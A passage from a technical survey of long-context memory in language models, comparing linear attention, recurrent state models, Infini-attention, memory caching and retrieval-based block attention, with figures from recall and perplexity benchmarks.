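Suitable text is also limited, because a long sequence teaches long-range reading only where later tokens depend on distant ones. Even training on full-length sequences doesn't guarantee that a model will use them well. Llama-3.1-8B has a training length of 128,000 tokens but scores 69.9 at that length, well below the 85.6 that Hsieh and colleagues set as the threshold for an effective length.

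## Experiments on fixed-size memories

A fixed-size memory keeps the work per token constant however long the text grows. The bit-counting bound shows that such a memory must fail at exact recall on long enough texts, but the Mamba models in the copying experiments failed long before they ran out of bits. Experiments on other fixed-size designs help explain why, and researchers have tried several fixes.

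### Linear attention and interference

Full attention keeps a separate key and value for every token, while linear attention adds them all into one matrix. When token $t$ arrives, the model multiplies its value $v_t$ by its key $k_t$ and adds the result to the total:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top = \sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top$$

With keys and values of dimension $d$, the matrix has $d^2$ numbers however long the text is. To read it, the model multiplies it by a query:

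$$M_t\, q = \sum_{i \le t} (k_i \cdot q)\, v_i$$

This is the attention formula without the softmax. Practical versions also pass queries and keys through a feature function and divide by a running total, as random feature attention does.

Suppose every key has length 1 and the query equals one of the stored keys, $k_j$. The memory returns

$$M_t\, k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

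The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference from the other tokens. For the interference to be zero whatever the values are, every product $k_i \cdot k_j$ between different keys must be zero, so the keys must be perpendicular to one another. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ perpendicular directions, so exact recall is limited to $d$ tokens, or about a paragraph of text for a head with 128 dimensions. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) concludes that a linear-attention model may be over capacity whenever the text is longer than the key dimension.

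A little interference may do no harm, but interference grows with the number of stored pairs. If the keys point in random directions, each product $k_i \cdot k_j$ is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, and the squared length of the interference from $N$ stored pairs is about $N/d$ times that of the correct value. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) derives the same ratio. With a million tokens and 128 dimensions, the interference is about 88 times as long as the correct value.

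Recall can tolerate more noise than this if the model only has to pick the right value from a list. The noise spreads over all the dimensions of the value, so little of it points towards any one wrong candidate. For random keys and values, choosing the best match among $V$ candidates works for up to roughly $d^2/(2\ln V)$ pairs, which is about 750 for 128 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257. So the number of tokens a head can recall grows with the size of its matrix, as the bit count would suggest. In real text, though, similar tokens tend to have similar keys, which interfere more. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) splits the retrieval error into a part that shrinks as the memory gets larger and a part that comes from similarity between keys, which extra memory does not remove.

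The feature function can make this worse. A common choice, ELU + 1, maps every entry to a positive number. Two vectors with only positive entries always have a positive dot product, so no two keys can be perpendicular.

Linear attention also has trouble with changes. If a text first places Alice in Paris and later in Rome, the matrix returns a mixture of the two. The delta rule repairs this by looking up what the memory currently returns for the new key and storing only the difference:

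$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \theta_t\,(v_t - M_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

If the step size $\theta_t$ is 1 and the key has length 1, the memory returns exactly $v_t$ for that key after the update. The rule does not raise the limit of $d$, because with more than $d$ keys, some key is a weighted sum of the others. Reading is linear, so for that key the memory must return the same weighted sum of the others' values.

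### Decay and slots

State space models such as Mamba let the old state fade. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, write the update as

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. The same form covers linear attention, in which $A_t$ leaves the old state unchanged. If $A_t$ instead multiplies the state by 0.99 at each step, the interference levels off at what about 50 undecayed pairs would cause, and recent tokens stay readable in a text of any length. But a token 1,000 steps back keeps only 0.004% of its original weight. Models like Mamba compute $A_t$ from the input, so they can hold some content for longer, at the expense of room for new content.

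Another approach is to keep softmax attention but give it a fixed number of slots to read. Peng, Kasai and colleagues (2021), in *ABC*, which stands for attention with bounded-memory control, showed that many designs work this way and differ only in how they write. Each token gets a control vector $\phi_i$ with one number per slot, which sets how much of its key and value goes into each:

$$\tilde K = \sum_i \phi_i \otimes k_i, \qquad \tilde V = \sum_i \phi_i \otimes v_i$$

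Full attention has as many slots as tokens, and each token writes only to its own slot. A sliding window moves all the slots up by one at each step, drops the oldest token and writes the new one into the free slot. Linformer, an earlier method, learns a control vector for each position in the text. Other methods write each token into the slot of its nearest cluster.

In these methods, the control vector depends on a token's position or on a fixed rule. The learned version of ABC instead computes it from the token's content with a small network, then normalises so that each slot holds a weighted average of the past. Peng, Kasai and colleagues point out that each slot works like attention with a query that is fixed once training ends. This is a weakness because, in the contract example, the network has to set how much of the penalty rate on page 3 to keep before anyone asks about it. On translation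 and language modelling, the learned version ran faster than a standard transformer with little or no loss of accuracy, but it did much worse on whole books.

### LAVO on PG-19

Zhang and colleagues built their method, LAVO (linear attention via orthogonal memory), to avoid wasting slots on overlapping content. It works as follows:

1. Before training, choose $r$ perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_r$ (64 in their language models).
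2. For each token vector $x_t$, compute its dot product with each $b_i$. This gives $r$ numbers, written $B x_t$.
3. Update the running mean of these numbers: $H_t = \big((t-1)H_{t-1} + B x_t\big)/t$.
4. Multiply each $b_i$ by its number in $H_t$ to get $r$ memory vectors, and let the query attend to them with an ordinary softmax.
5. Separately, let the query attend to a short window of recent tokens, adding a learned score for each distance.
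6. Average the two outputs.

Before step 2, local attention mixes information between the tokens in each window, so the averaged vectors already contain some information about neighbouring tokens.

The running mean of $B x_t$ equals $B$ applied to the mean of all the token vectors, so the long-range memory contains only a projection of that mean. The orthogonal vectors keep the 64 slots from repeating one another, but the tokens are still averaged together. In a text of a million tokens, each token contributes a millionth of the average.

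Zhang and colleagues trained 12-layer models with 122 to 155 million parameters on 8,192-token sequences from PG-19, and measured perplexity at that length and two longer ones.

| Method | 8,192 tokens | 12,288 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention with rotary encoding | 15.09 | 20.11 | 34.84 |
| S4D (a state space model) | 15.78 | 51.96 | not reported |
| ABC | 31.53 | 86.78 | 147.43 |
| Local window | 19.73 | 21.24 | 22.16 |
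| LAVO | 19.43 | 19.41 | 19.40 |

LAVO's perplexity is the only one that does not rise, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a longer context improves its predictions. Its perplexity falls from 19.43 to 19.40, an improvement of 0.0015 nats per token. A longer test sequence would produce some improvement anyway, because a smaller share of its tokens are near the start, where any model has little context.

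Full attention beats LAVO by 0.25 nats within its training length. Its perplexity rises on longer inputs, but one could avoid this by cutting a book into pieces of 8,192 tokens and reading each piece separately. That would keep the perplexity at about 15.1 for a text of any length, compared with 19.4 for LAVO. At 16,384 tokens, LAVO ran about 1.3 times as fast as full attention with FlashAttention, an optimised implementation, and used about as much memory.

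The comparison with the local-window model is the most informative about LAVO's long-range memory, because the local model has none. At 8,192 tokens, LAVO is ahead by only 0.015 nats, even though the settings list a window of just 16 tokens for the local model. The gap grows to 0.13 nats at 16,384 tokens, but position encoding probably explains most of that. Zhang and colleagues removed GPT-2's position signals, which are tied to absolute positions, from the LAVO model. If the local model kept them, it had not been trained on positions beyond 8,192. There is no other obvious reason for a model with a fixed 16-token window to get worse on longer inputs.

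In the "almost unbounded" experiment, LAVO was trained on 2,048 tokens and tested on up to 128,000. Perplexity fell gradually as the text grew, and was lowest with a window of 64 tokens among the sizes tested. Without an optimised implementation such as FlashAttention, LAVO was the only method that could process 128,000 tokens on the GPU used. The result shows that a model combining a running mean with a short window can process very long text without breaking down, but a sliding window with relative positions can do that too.

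### Infini-attention and a failed reproduction

Infini-attention adds linear attention's matrix to an ordinary transformer. Munkhdalai, Faruqui and Gopal (2024), in *Leave No Context Behind*, divide the text into blocks, usually of 2,048 tokens. Within a block, each head uses standard attention. When the block ends, the head adds its keys and values to its matrix and discards them. For the next block, it reads the matrix with the same queries it uses for local attention. A gate then combines the two results:

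$$A = g\,A_{\text{memory}} + (1-g)\,A_{\text{local}}, \qquad g = \text{sigmoid}(\beta)$$

Each head learns a single number $\beta$, so the method adds almost no parameters, and developers can insert it into a pretrained model. One version writes to the memory using the delta rule.

For a model with 12 layers and 8 heads of dimension 128, the matrices and their running totals hold 1.6 million numbers. A full KV cache would hold 24,576 numbers per token, so the memory is the size of a cache for about 65 tokens. After training on sequences of 32,768 tokens, the model reached a perplexity of 9.65 on PG-19. Memorizing Transformers, which search a store of 65,000 past keys and values in one layer, reached 11.37 with a memory 114 times as large. Munkhdalai and colleagues did not include a model with full attention over the same 32,768 tokens, so the comparison does not show how much the compression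 worsens perplexity.

Their best-known result is on the passkey test. They replaced the attention in a one-billion-parameter model, continued its pretraining on inputs of 4,000 tokens, and fine-tuned it on the passkey task for 400 steps with inputs of 5,000 tokens. The delta-rule version then found the number every time in inputs of a million tokens, wherever the number was hidden. Before the fine-tuning, the same model scored 97% when the number was near the end of the text, where local attention could reach it, and 6 to 7% when the number was at the start or in the middle.

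The filler in this test suits the memory. It repeats the same few sentences about grass, sky and sun, so its keys and values are much the same each time. The delta rule stores only what the memory does not already return, which should be close to nothing for the thousandth copy of a sentence. The passkey is the only new content in a million tokens, and the fine-tuning taught the model what it looks like. A million tokens of contracts would be a very different test, because every page adds new information.

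Hugging Face's *A failed experiment* (2024) describes an attempt to extend Llama 3 8B's context to a million tokens with this method. The team began with a 200-million-parameter model. Its continuations were related to earlier blocks, which suggested that it was using the memory, but it could not reproduce exact content. Llama 3 8B also failed to find a needle in an earlier block. About 95% of the gates had stayed near 0.5, and the team calculated that, at their learning rate, $\beta$ could have moved by only about 0.03 in the entire run.

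Raising the learning rate for the gates helped the small model continue earlier text, but it still failed every time the needle was in the first of two blocks and succeeded only when the needle was in the second, which it did every time. The team then trained on 16 short blocks instead of a few long ones and removed weight decay from the gates, since this training penalty pulls parameters towards zero. The gate values spread out between 0 and 1, and the model passed some passkey prompts. It remained unreliable, and recall got worse each time the model compressed another block into the memory. Hugging Face concluded that YaRN and similar methods were better ways to extend a pretrained model's context.

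The failed reproduction shows that the method depends heavily on training details. It doesn't prove that the original result was wrong, especially since most of the work used a small model and the team spent 90% of its time on convergence problems. The errors also fit the interference formula, because a memory that returns a blurred mixture of values can convey an earlier block's topic but not a particular number. The team also learned that training loss is a poor guide to output quality, since at one point it kept falling even though a bug had left the model unable to write coherent text.

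### Why recurrent models drift

Recurrent models can perform much worse on text longer than their training length, even though they apply the same update at every token. S4D's perplexity more than tripled when the text grew from 8,192 to 12,288 tokens. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found a similar rise in the official Mamba models beyond their training length of 2,048.

They measured how much the start of a text affects a much later prediction. Let $p(y \mid x_{0:T})$ be the probability a model gives to the next token $y$ after reading the whole text, and $p(y \mid x_{t:T})$ its probability if it starts reading at token $t$. Their measure, effective remembrance, is

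$$\text{EffRem}_T(t) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \big|\,p(y \mid x_{0:T}) - p(y \mid x_{t:T})\,\big|$$

The measure compares the model's predictions with and without the first $t$ tokens. It is 0 if those tokens make no difference and 1 if the two predictions have nothing in common. Dropping a few tokens from the start of an 8,192-token text greatly changed the prediction of Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion parameters, though it should hardly matter. The state also drifted. In a smaller Mamba-2 model, its standard deviation was almost twice as large at 8,192 tokens as at 2,048.

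Their explanation is that each training sequence starts from a state of zeros and ends after 2,048 tokens, so the models learn to read only the states that arise in that range. Longer texts produce states not seen in training. If this is right, the problem should come from overfitting, and in one experiment it did. A model with a training length of 1,024 tokens began to fail on longer text only after training on more than 7.5 times the data that a standard rule recommends for its size.

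If this is right, a model should need only a realistic starting state, not long training texts. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested this by training the Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with different starting states.

| Starting state | Result on texts of up to 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Random noise of fixed size | Slight improvement in the smallest model, none in the larger two |
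| Random noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Large improvement in the two smaller models, but not at 1.3 billion parameters |
| Final state from a different text (state passing) | Stable perplexity in all three |
| Final state from the previous piece of the same text | Stable perplexity in all three |

Results improved as the starting state got closer to a real one, which is good evidence for the hypothesis. With 500 steps of state passing, the models stayed stable up to 128,000 tokens.

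State passing might work by teaching a model to ignore its past. The state comes from an unrelated text and doesn't help with the current one, so the model does best to ignore it. Effective remembrance did fall after state passing, as this would predict. The recall tests therefore matter more than the perplexity, and they show that the repaired models still use distant text. On BABILong, a Mamba-2 model with 780 million parameters did markedly better after state passing, at lengths up to 256,000 tokens. A model of the same size, fine-tuned on 2,048-token inputs with fitted noise as the initial state, solved the passkey test perfectly at 256,000 tokens.

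Copying arbitrary text remained hard. Small Mamba-2 models trained to copy strings of 50 to 100 tokens copied 27% of the characters correctly in strings of 300 tokens. State passing, which removes drift, raised this to 47%, so drift caused only some of the errors.

### Memories that learn while reading

Writing to a memory can also be a form of training. Suppose the matrix $M$ is a model that should output $v_t$ when given $k_t$. If its loss is $-v_t \cdot (M k_t)$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\theta$ adds $\theta\, v_t k_t^\top$ to $M$, which is the linear attention update. If the loss is the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert M k_t - v_t\rVert^2$, the step is the delta rule.

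Bayat, Behrouz and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEUS*, use this view to describe Titans, a design from 2025 that adds two terms to the squared-error update:

$$S_t = \theta_t\,(v_t - M_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top + \eta_t\, S_{t-1}, \qquad M_t = S_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1}$$

The first term of $S_t$ is the delta rule's change to the memory, which is large when the memory predicts the value badly, so unexpected tokens change the memory most. The running sum $S_t$ carries part of each change forward to the next few tokens, which may matter because the details often come just after an unexpected token. The factor $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory to erase. In Titans the memory can be a small neural network instead of a matrix, so the limit on linear reading does not apply to it.

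*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* drops the keys and values and trains the language model itself on the text it is reading. The model has sliding-window attention over 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes one gradient step on its own next-token loss, changing only one feed-forward layer in each block of the last quarter of the network. A second feed-forward layer in each of these blocks stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pretraining. By the time a token leaves the window, it has already affected the weights.

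The starting weights must suit this process. Ordinary pretraining minimises the loss of a model that stays fixed, so the paper instead minimises the loss after the updates, which requires differentiating through the gradient steps. In a toy experiment, the paper used a transformer without attention, which can use only the current token. After ordinary pretraining, updating the weights while reading was only slightly better than leaving them fixed. When training took the updates into account, the loss over 128 tokens came close to that of full attention.

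With 3 billion parameters, the method had a slightly lower loss than full attention, and the gap stayed constant as the context grew to 128,000 tokens. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model that uses the delta rule, fell further behind full attention as the context grew. The method was 2.7 times as fast as full attention at 128,000 tokens, and its time per token does not depend on the length. But the differences in loss are small. Among models with 760 million parameters, the loss was 2.827 nats for the sliding window alone, 2.818 for a version that learned to predict values from keys, and 2.805 for the full method. Full attention was far better on retrieval.

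Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, add a memory of this kind to pretrained models that keep their full attention. In selected feed-forward layers, the key is the layer's internal activation at one token, and the value is a projection of the layer's input at the next token. Before the model answers, it fits a correction to the layer's weights on up to 8,192 tokens of the input:

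$$\Delta W = R\,X^\top (X X^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The columns of $X$ are the keys, and $R$ is the difference between the values and the layer's current outputs. The inverse matrix compensates for overlap between the keys, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable.

The experiment therefore tests interference directly in a pretrained model. Leaving out the inverse turns the correction into a plain sum of products, as in linear attention. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, Llama-3.1-8B's average RULER score between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens fell from 55.8 to 12.6, which they attribute to a few frequent key directions dominating the sum. Including the inverse raised the score from 55.8 to 59.7, and three other models gained 2.9 to 4.1 points. On 215 questions from LongBench v2, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 25.6% to 31.2%. This result is promising but weak, because random guessing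 scores 25% and the margin of error for 215 questions is about six points. The method also keeps the whole KV cache, so it improves how a model uses a long context without reducing the memory needed to store it.

### Releasing capacity gradually

Bayat and colleagues argue that fixed-size memories also fail because the model writes the first tokens of a text into an empty memory. Nothing forces the model to compress these tokens, so they spread over all the available space, and later tokens have to overwrite them or mix with them.

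Their remedy, Proteus, divides the memory into 16 equal parts and opens them one at a time over the training length of 8,192 tokens. The model can read and write only the first part during the first 512 tokens, only the first two during the next 512, and so on, until the whole memory is open for the last 512. The total size and the update rule stay the same, so the method works with many designs. Bayat and colleagues applied it to several, including the recurrent models Titans and Comba.

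It improved perplexity modestly. For Titans with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 15.36 to 14.94. Retrieval improved more, at least at 16,384 tokens, twice the training length. The table gives the percentage of needles found.

| Hidden item | Transformer | Comba | Comba with Proteus | Titans | Titans with Proteus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repeated filler | 83.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 |
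| Number in a haystack | 96.4 | 13.4 | 21.2 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
| 32-digit identifier | 48.4 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 21.4 | 29.8 |

The schedule opens no new space after 8,192 tokens. Bayat and colleagues attribute the gains at 16,384 tokens to the cleaner summary of the early text, which then degrades more slowly. The method therefore delays interference, but to keep opening new space, the designer would have to know the length of the text in advance or let the memory grow.

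### Low loss and poor retrieval

The same experiments provide the best evidence both for and against fixed-size memories. Titans had a lower perplexity than a transformer of the same size (15.36 versus 17.04), but found far fewer needles in the tests that did not use repeated filler. When Bayat and colleagues hid several keys in a 16,384-token input and asked for the value of one, Titans answered correctly 11.8% of the time (16.8% with Proteus) and the transformer 60.8%.

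Sharan and colleagues' theorem helps explain the low loss. It implies that forgetting the distant past raises loss only slightly on average, so a model with a good summary and a recent window can predict most tokens well. Forgetting can even improve predictions. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's unrepaired models predicted badly because old tokens had too much influence on their state, and decay limits this interference. A fixed-size memory is therefore a reasonable choice for a model that needs to track the topic and tone of a conversation for weeks with constant compute per token.

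The evidence suggests that fixed-size memories are worse than full attention at exact recall, although they cope better than unmodified full attention just beyond the training length. Huang compared models with about three billion parameters on RULER.

| Model | Training length | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2,000 | 36.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mamba2 | 2,000 | 32.9 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
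| RecurrentGemma, instruction-tuned | 2,000 | 79.5 | 44.3 | 24.2 | 14.2 |
| RWKV (a recurrent model) | 4,000 | 55.3 | 37.5 | 23.7 | 13.8 |

The recurrent models' scores decline steadily instead of collapsing, but they decline even on inputs shorter than the training length. RWKV lost a third of its score between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, both within its training range, so unfamiliar states can't be the cause of that drop.

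Huang also found that the kind of filler makes a large difference. At 4,096 tokens, twice its training length, Mamba2 retrieved a number hidden among repeated sentences 57 to 80% of the time, depending on the number's position. When the filler was essays, it never retrieved the number. Infini-attention's successful test at a million tokens also used repeated filler, so it probably overstates what such a memory can do with ordinary text.

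RecurrentGemma combines a recurrent state with attention over a local window. In a single-needle test at twice its training length, it found almost every needle in the second half of the text and none in the first 40%, as one would expect if it found needles only through the window. RWKV, which has no window, found 81% of the needles at twice its own training length, so a recurrent state can retain one needle. Such states fail on RULER's harder tasks, which require keeping many keys or values. Saving copies of the state at intervals would preserve more keys and values, but the memory would then grow with the text.

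## Experiments on memories that grow with the text

A recurrent model can keep more of a long text if it periodically saves a copy of its memory. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Caching*, tried this on several recurrent designs. They divided the text into segments and saved the memory at the end of each one. When the model processes later tokens, it can read the saved copies as well as its current memory. A new segment can start with an empty memory or with the memory from the end of the previous segment.

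Saved copies should reduce interference. In a matrix memory with 128-dimensional keys, interference would fall from about 88 times the length of the correct value for a million tokens to about 1.4 times for a segment of 256. A segment that short has few enough tokens for such a matrix to pick out the right one.

### Reading many memories at once

Let $M_t$ be the current memory, in segment $s$, and $M^{(i)}$ the copy saved after segment $i$. The simplest read-out, residual memory, puts the query $q_t$ to every copy and adds up the answers:

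$$y_t = M_t(q_t) + \sum_{i<s} M^{(i)}(q_t)$$

For linear attention this adds no capacity. The memory there is a matrix and reading it is a multiplication, so

$$y_t = \Big(M_t + \sum_{i<s} M^{(i)}\Big)\, q_t$$

The model could add the saved matrices together in advance and store only the total, which has a fixed size. If every segment starts from an empty matrix, the total equals the matrix that plain linear attention would have built. If each segment starts from the previous segment's final matrix, the total counts early tokens more often than recent ones.

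The gated read-out gives each copy a weight that depends on the current token:

$$y_t = \gamma_t^{(s)} M_t(q_t) + \sum_{i<s} \gamma_t^{(i)} M^{(i)}(q_t), \qquad \gamma_t^{(i)} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\,(u_t \cdot m_i)$$

Here $u_t$ is a learned projection of the current token and $m_i$ is the average of the token vectors in segment $i$. Since the weights change with every token, a total computed in advance cannot replace the copies, so the memory grows with the text.

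Memory Soup mixes the weights of the memories instead of their outputs. If $W^{(i)}$ are the weights of copy $i$, the model builds a temporary memory with weights $\sum_i \gamma_t^{(i)} W^{(i)}$ for each token and applies it to the query. This gives the same result as gating when each memory is a matrix, but not when it is a small neural network, as in Titans, because the network's output is not linear in its weights.

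Sparse selective caching computes the score $u_t \cdot m_i$ for every segment but reads only the $k$ copies with the highest scores, plus the current memory. The other copies can stay off the GPU.

Updating the memory takes the same work per token as before, but the first three methods read up to $N$ memories per token, so processing a text of $L$ tokens in $N$ segments takes $O(NL)$ work. With $N=1$ this is an ordinary recurrent model. With $N=L$, every token has its own memory and the work is the same as for attention. With segments of a fixed length $C$, $N$ equals $L/C$ and the work is $L^2/C$, which is quadratic again, with the same constant-factor saving as block summaries. Segment lengths could instead follow the binary form of $L$, so that a text of 37 tokens would have segments of 32, 4 and 1. $N$ would then grow only as $\log L$, but in a text of about 16,000 tokens a single memory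 would have to hold the first 8,000 or so.

Short segments also save no space compared with a KV cache. A $d \times d$ matrix holds $d^2$ numbers, while a token's key and value together hold $2d$. A saved matrix is therefore smaller than the KV cache of its segment only when the segment is longer than $d/2$ tokens, or 64 tokens for 128 dimensions. Behrouz and colleagues tried segments of 16 to 512 tokens.

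### What caching gains

The table shows the gated read-out, which did best in most tests. DLA is linear attention with a small neural network as its memory. The perplexities are for models with 1.3 billion parameters. The needle tests use inputs of 16,000 tokens, the same length used in training for those tests.

| Test | Transformer | DLA | DLA, gated | Titans | Titans, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
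| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 17.92 | 16.31 | 16.08 | 15.60 | 15.37 |
| Passkey found (%) | 79.8 | 44.0 | 82.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Number in a haystack (%) | 94.2 | 28.2 | 54.8 | 75.4 | 88.2 |
| 32-digit identifier (%) | 40.8 | 4.0 | 18.2 | 21.2 | 32.2 |
| Average on six recall datasets (%) | 41.0 | 30.5 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 40.5 |

For Titans, caching lowers the loss by only 0.015 nats per token, but it closes nearly all of the average gap to the transformer on the recall datasets. Both results would be expected if few tokens depend on exact recall. But on FDA, a dataset of filings with the US Food and Drug Administration, gated Titans scored 52.6% on 16,000-token inputs and the transformer 71.0%. Gated Titans also fell behind at 16,000 tokens on the identifier test, after beating the transformer at 4,000 (89.4% against 78.0%) and tying with it at 8,000.

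Most of the gain seems to come from choosing the right segment. Titans with saved copies but no gates scored 32.4% on the recall datasets, barely above the 31.8% of Titans without saved copies. Adding gates that ignored the content of the segments raised the score to 33.0%.

Results were mixed on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, although Behrouz and colleagues write that every cached variant beat its base model. Gated Titans improved on nine of the 14 tasks and got worse on five, including a question-classification task where it fell from 37.1% to 14.8%. The recall tests show that saved states make up for much of the recurrent models' weakness within the training length. But none of these tests goes beyond 16,000 tokens, so they don't show what happens at a million, where a model with 256-token segments would have to choose among about 3,900 saved states.

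### From a moving cache to retrieved blocks

Other designs keep the keys and values themselves and learn which to read. They build on Transformer-XL (2019), which processes a text in segments and lets each segment attend to stored states from the previous one. Rae and colleagues' Compressive Transformer compresses several of the oldest states into one and moves the result to a second buffer, instead of discarding them immediately. Both buffers have a fixed length, so old text is still dropped eventually.

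Landmark Attention removed that limit. Mohtashami and Jaggi put a special landmark token after every 50 tokens and let it act as a gate to its block. For a token $j$ in an earlier block $b$, the attention weight is a product:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \underbrace{\operatorname{softmax}(\text{landmark of } b)}_{\text{among other landmarks and the current block}} \times \underbrace{\operatorname{softmax}(j)}_{\text{within block } b}$$

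The landmarks compete with the tokens of the current block for attention weight, so attending to a distant block leaves less weight for the current one. At inference, the model scores the landmarks and loads only the blocks whose landmarks score highest. It treats all but the most recent blocks as equally distant, which avoids positions that did not occur in training.

A 12-layer model trained this way on sequences of 512 tokens had a perplexity of 16.2 on PG-19 at that length and 14.7 at 4,096, while reading at most 470 tokens per step. A Transformer-XL trained on segments of 2,048 tokens reached 14.6. Mohtashami and Jaggi also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, originally trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and it then found passkeys in texts of 32,000 tokens. According to Leng and colleagues, the method works on inputs up to about 64 times the training length.

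Landmark Attention computes full attention during training and becomes sparse only afterwards, so training on long texts takes a lot of computation. Two designs from 2025, DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention (NSA) and Moonshot AI's Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA), also select blocks during pretraining. According to Kubicek and colleagues, MoBA scores a block by the mean of its keys and NSA by a learned compressed key. *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods discard the score after selecting the blocks. The training loss therefore gives the model no direct signal that it should have ranked a block higher.

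### How the weight on a block carries the training signal

Retrieval-based transformers keep the score in the computation. Two of them are DRT, which combines block retrieval with a sliding window, and RAMba, which combines it with Mamba. Each token reads the distant past in two stages:

1. It computes a score $s_{t,i}$, the dot product of a retrieval query with the summary of each completed block $i$, and keeps the $k$ blocks with the highest scores.
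2. It runs ordinary attention inside each chosen block separately, which gives an output $o_{t,i}$ per block, and adds these outputs with weights $w_{t,i}$ derived from the scores:

$$O_t = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} w_{t,i}\; o_{t,i}$$

In Leng and colleagues' comparison, NSA corresponds to a weight of 1 for every chosen block. DRT gets the weights by applying a softmax to the scores. RAMba uses stick-breaking, in which the best block gets a share $\sigma(s)$ of the total weight, where $s$ is the block's score and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The next block gets its own share of what is left, and so on. Shares of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 would give weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.025.

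With softmax weights, the effect of a score on the output is

$$\frac{\partial O_t}{\partial s_{t,i}} = w_{t,i}\,(o_{t,i} - O_t)$$

Training raises block $i$'s score if moving the output towards that block's contents would lower the next-token loss, and lowers the score otherwise. Ordinary text is therefore enough to train the retrieval. Blocks outside the top $k$ get no such signal, so the model learns nothing from a useful block that it never picks.

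### Ablations of the block reader

Leng and colleagues tested which components of DRT matter, using models with about 240 million parameters and a training length of 4,096 tokens. The lower half of the layers used a 512-token sliding window. The models stored the states from the middle of the network in 64-token blocks, and the upper layers read the eight best blocks for every token, using stick-breaking weights.

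They varied three parts of this design. One is a block encoder, one or two transformer layers that process each block before the model stores it. They removed a lower layer for each encoder layer to keep the number of parameters constant. Another is a dedicated summary token, which the encoder reads along with the block and whose output becomes the block's summary. Without this token, the summary is the average of the block's vectors.

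The remaining part is the path by which retrieved content enters the network. Let $x$ be the input of an upper layer, $H(x)$ the retrieved content and $F$ the feed-forward network that follows. The usual design and the bypass are

$$x_{\text{out}} = x + H(x) + F\big(x + H(x)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x + F\big(x + H(x)\big)$$

With the bypass, retrieved content reaches later layers only after $F$ has processed it. The stored blocks come from the middle of the network, and Leng and colleagues reason that the blocks' raw content may disrupt the more abstract representations in later layers.

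The table gives the average score on three RULER tasks (a single needle, several queries and variable tracking).

| Encoder layers | Summary token | Bypass | 4K tokens | 128K | 1M | 8M | 32M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | 60.9 | 40.1 | 32.7 | 23.4 | 21.0 |
| 1 | no | no | 79.1 | 75.5 | 67.9 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| 1 | yes | no | 80.1 | 74.2 | 52.7 | 52.1 | 35.8 |
| 2 | no | no | 78.1 | 75.6 | 66.3 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
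| 2 | yes | no | 84.1 | 82.2 | 70.6 | 62.4 | 56.2 |
| 0 | no | yes | 78.1 | 73.0 | 63.4 | 44.6 | 39.0 |
| 1 | no | yes | 86.7 | 82.7 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 37.6 |
| 1 | yes | yes | 85.1 | 83.3 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| 2 | no | yes | 86.0 | 83.7 | 77.9 | 69.6 | 63.3 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 87.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 | 82.2 | 79.8 |

Adding the encoder alone makes the largest difference. At 32 million tokens, two encoder layers raise the most basic model's score from 21% to 60%, mostly because its variable-tracking score rises from 0% to 71%. The summary token and the bypass help mainly when used together. With one encoder layer, adding either of them alone lowers the score at 32 million tokens from 54% to below 40%, while adding both raises it to 75%.

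Small differences in the right-hand columns mean little. The percentages for single tasks at 32 million tokens are multiples of 1/89 or 1/55, so each comes from 89 or 55 prompts. The margin of error on an average is about five to eight points, and the full model leads all but one of the others by more than that.

The full model's advantage is in how it uses the blocks it chooses. Leng and colleagues found that, in a text of eight million tokens, nearly all variants usually included the block with the needle among the eight they chose, but they ranked it differently. The models answered much less accurately when that block had a low weight, and the encoder and summary token moved it up the ranking. The bypass raised accuracy even when the right block was already among the eight.

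On BABILong, the variants with an encoder consistently beat those without, and the best model kept high accuracy up to eight million tokens. Llama with YaRN fell to near-zero accuracy soon after inputs passed the training length, and Landmark Attention failed at 64,000 tokens and above. Leng and colleagues claim 32 million tokens for both benchmarks, but their BABILong curves stop at eight million.

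The same components also helped RAMba, which uses a different kind of layer for nearby text. At eight million tokens, the original RAMba averaged 18% on the RULER tasks, and the version with all the changes averaged 75%. The result is therefore less likely to depend on something peculiar to DRT.

### Does training have to be sparse?

Leng and colleagues also argue that a model must learn during pretraining to choose among many blocks. They varied the training length and the number of blocks each token could read.

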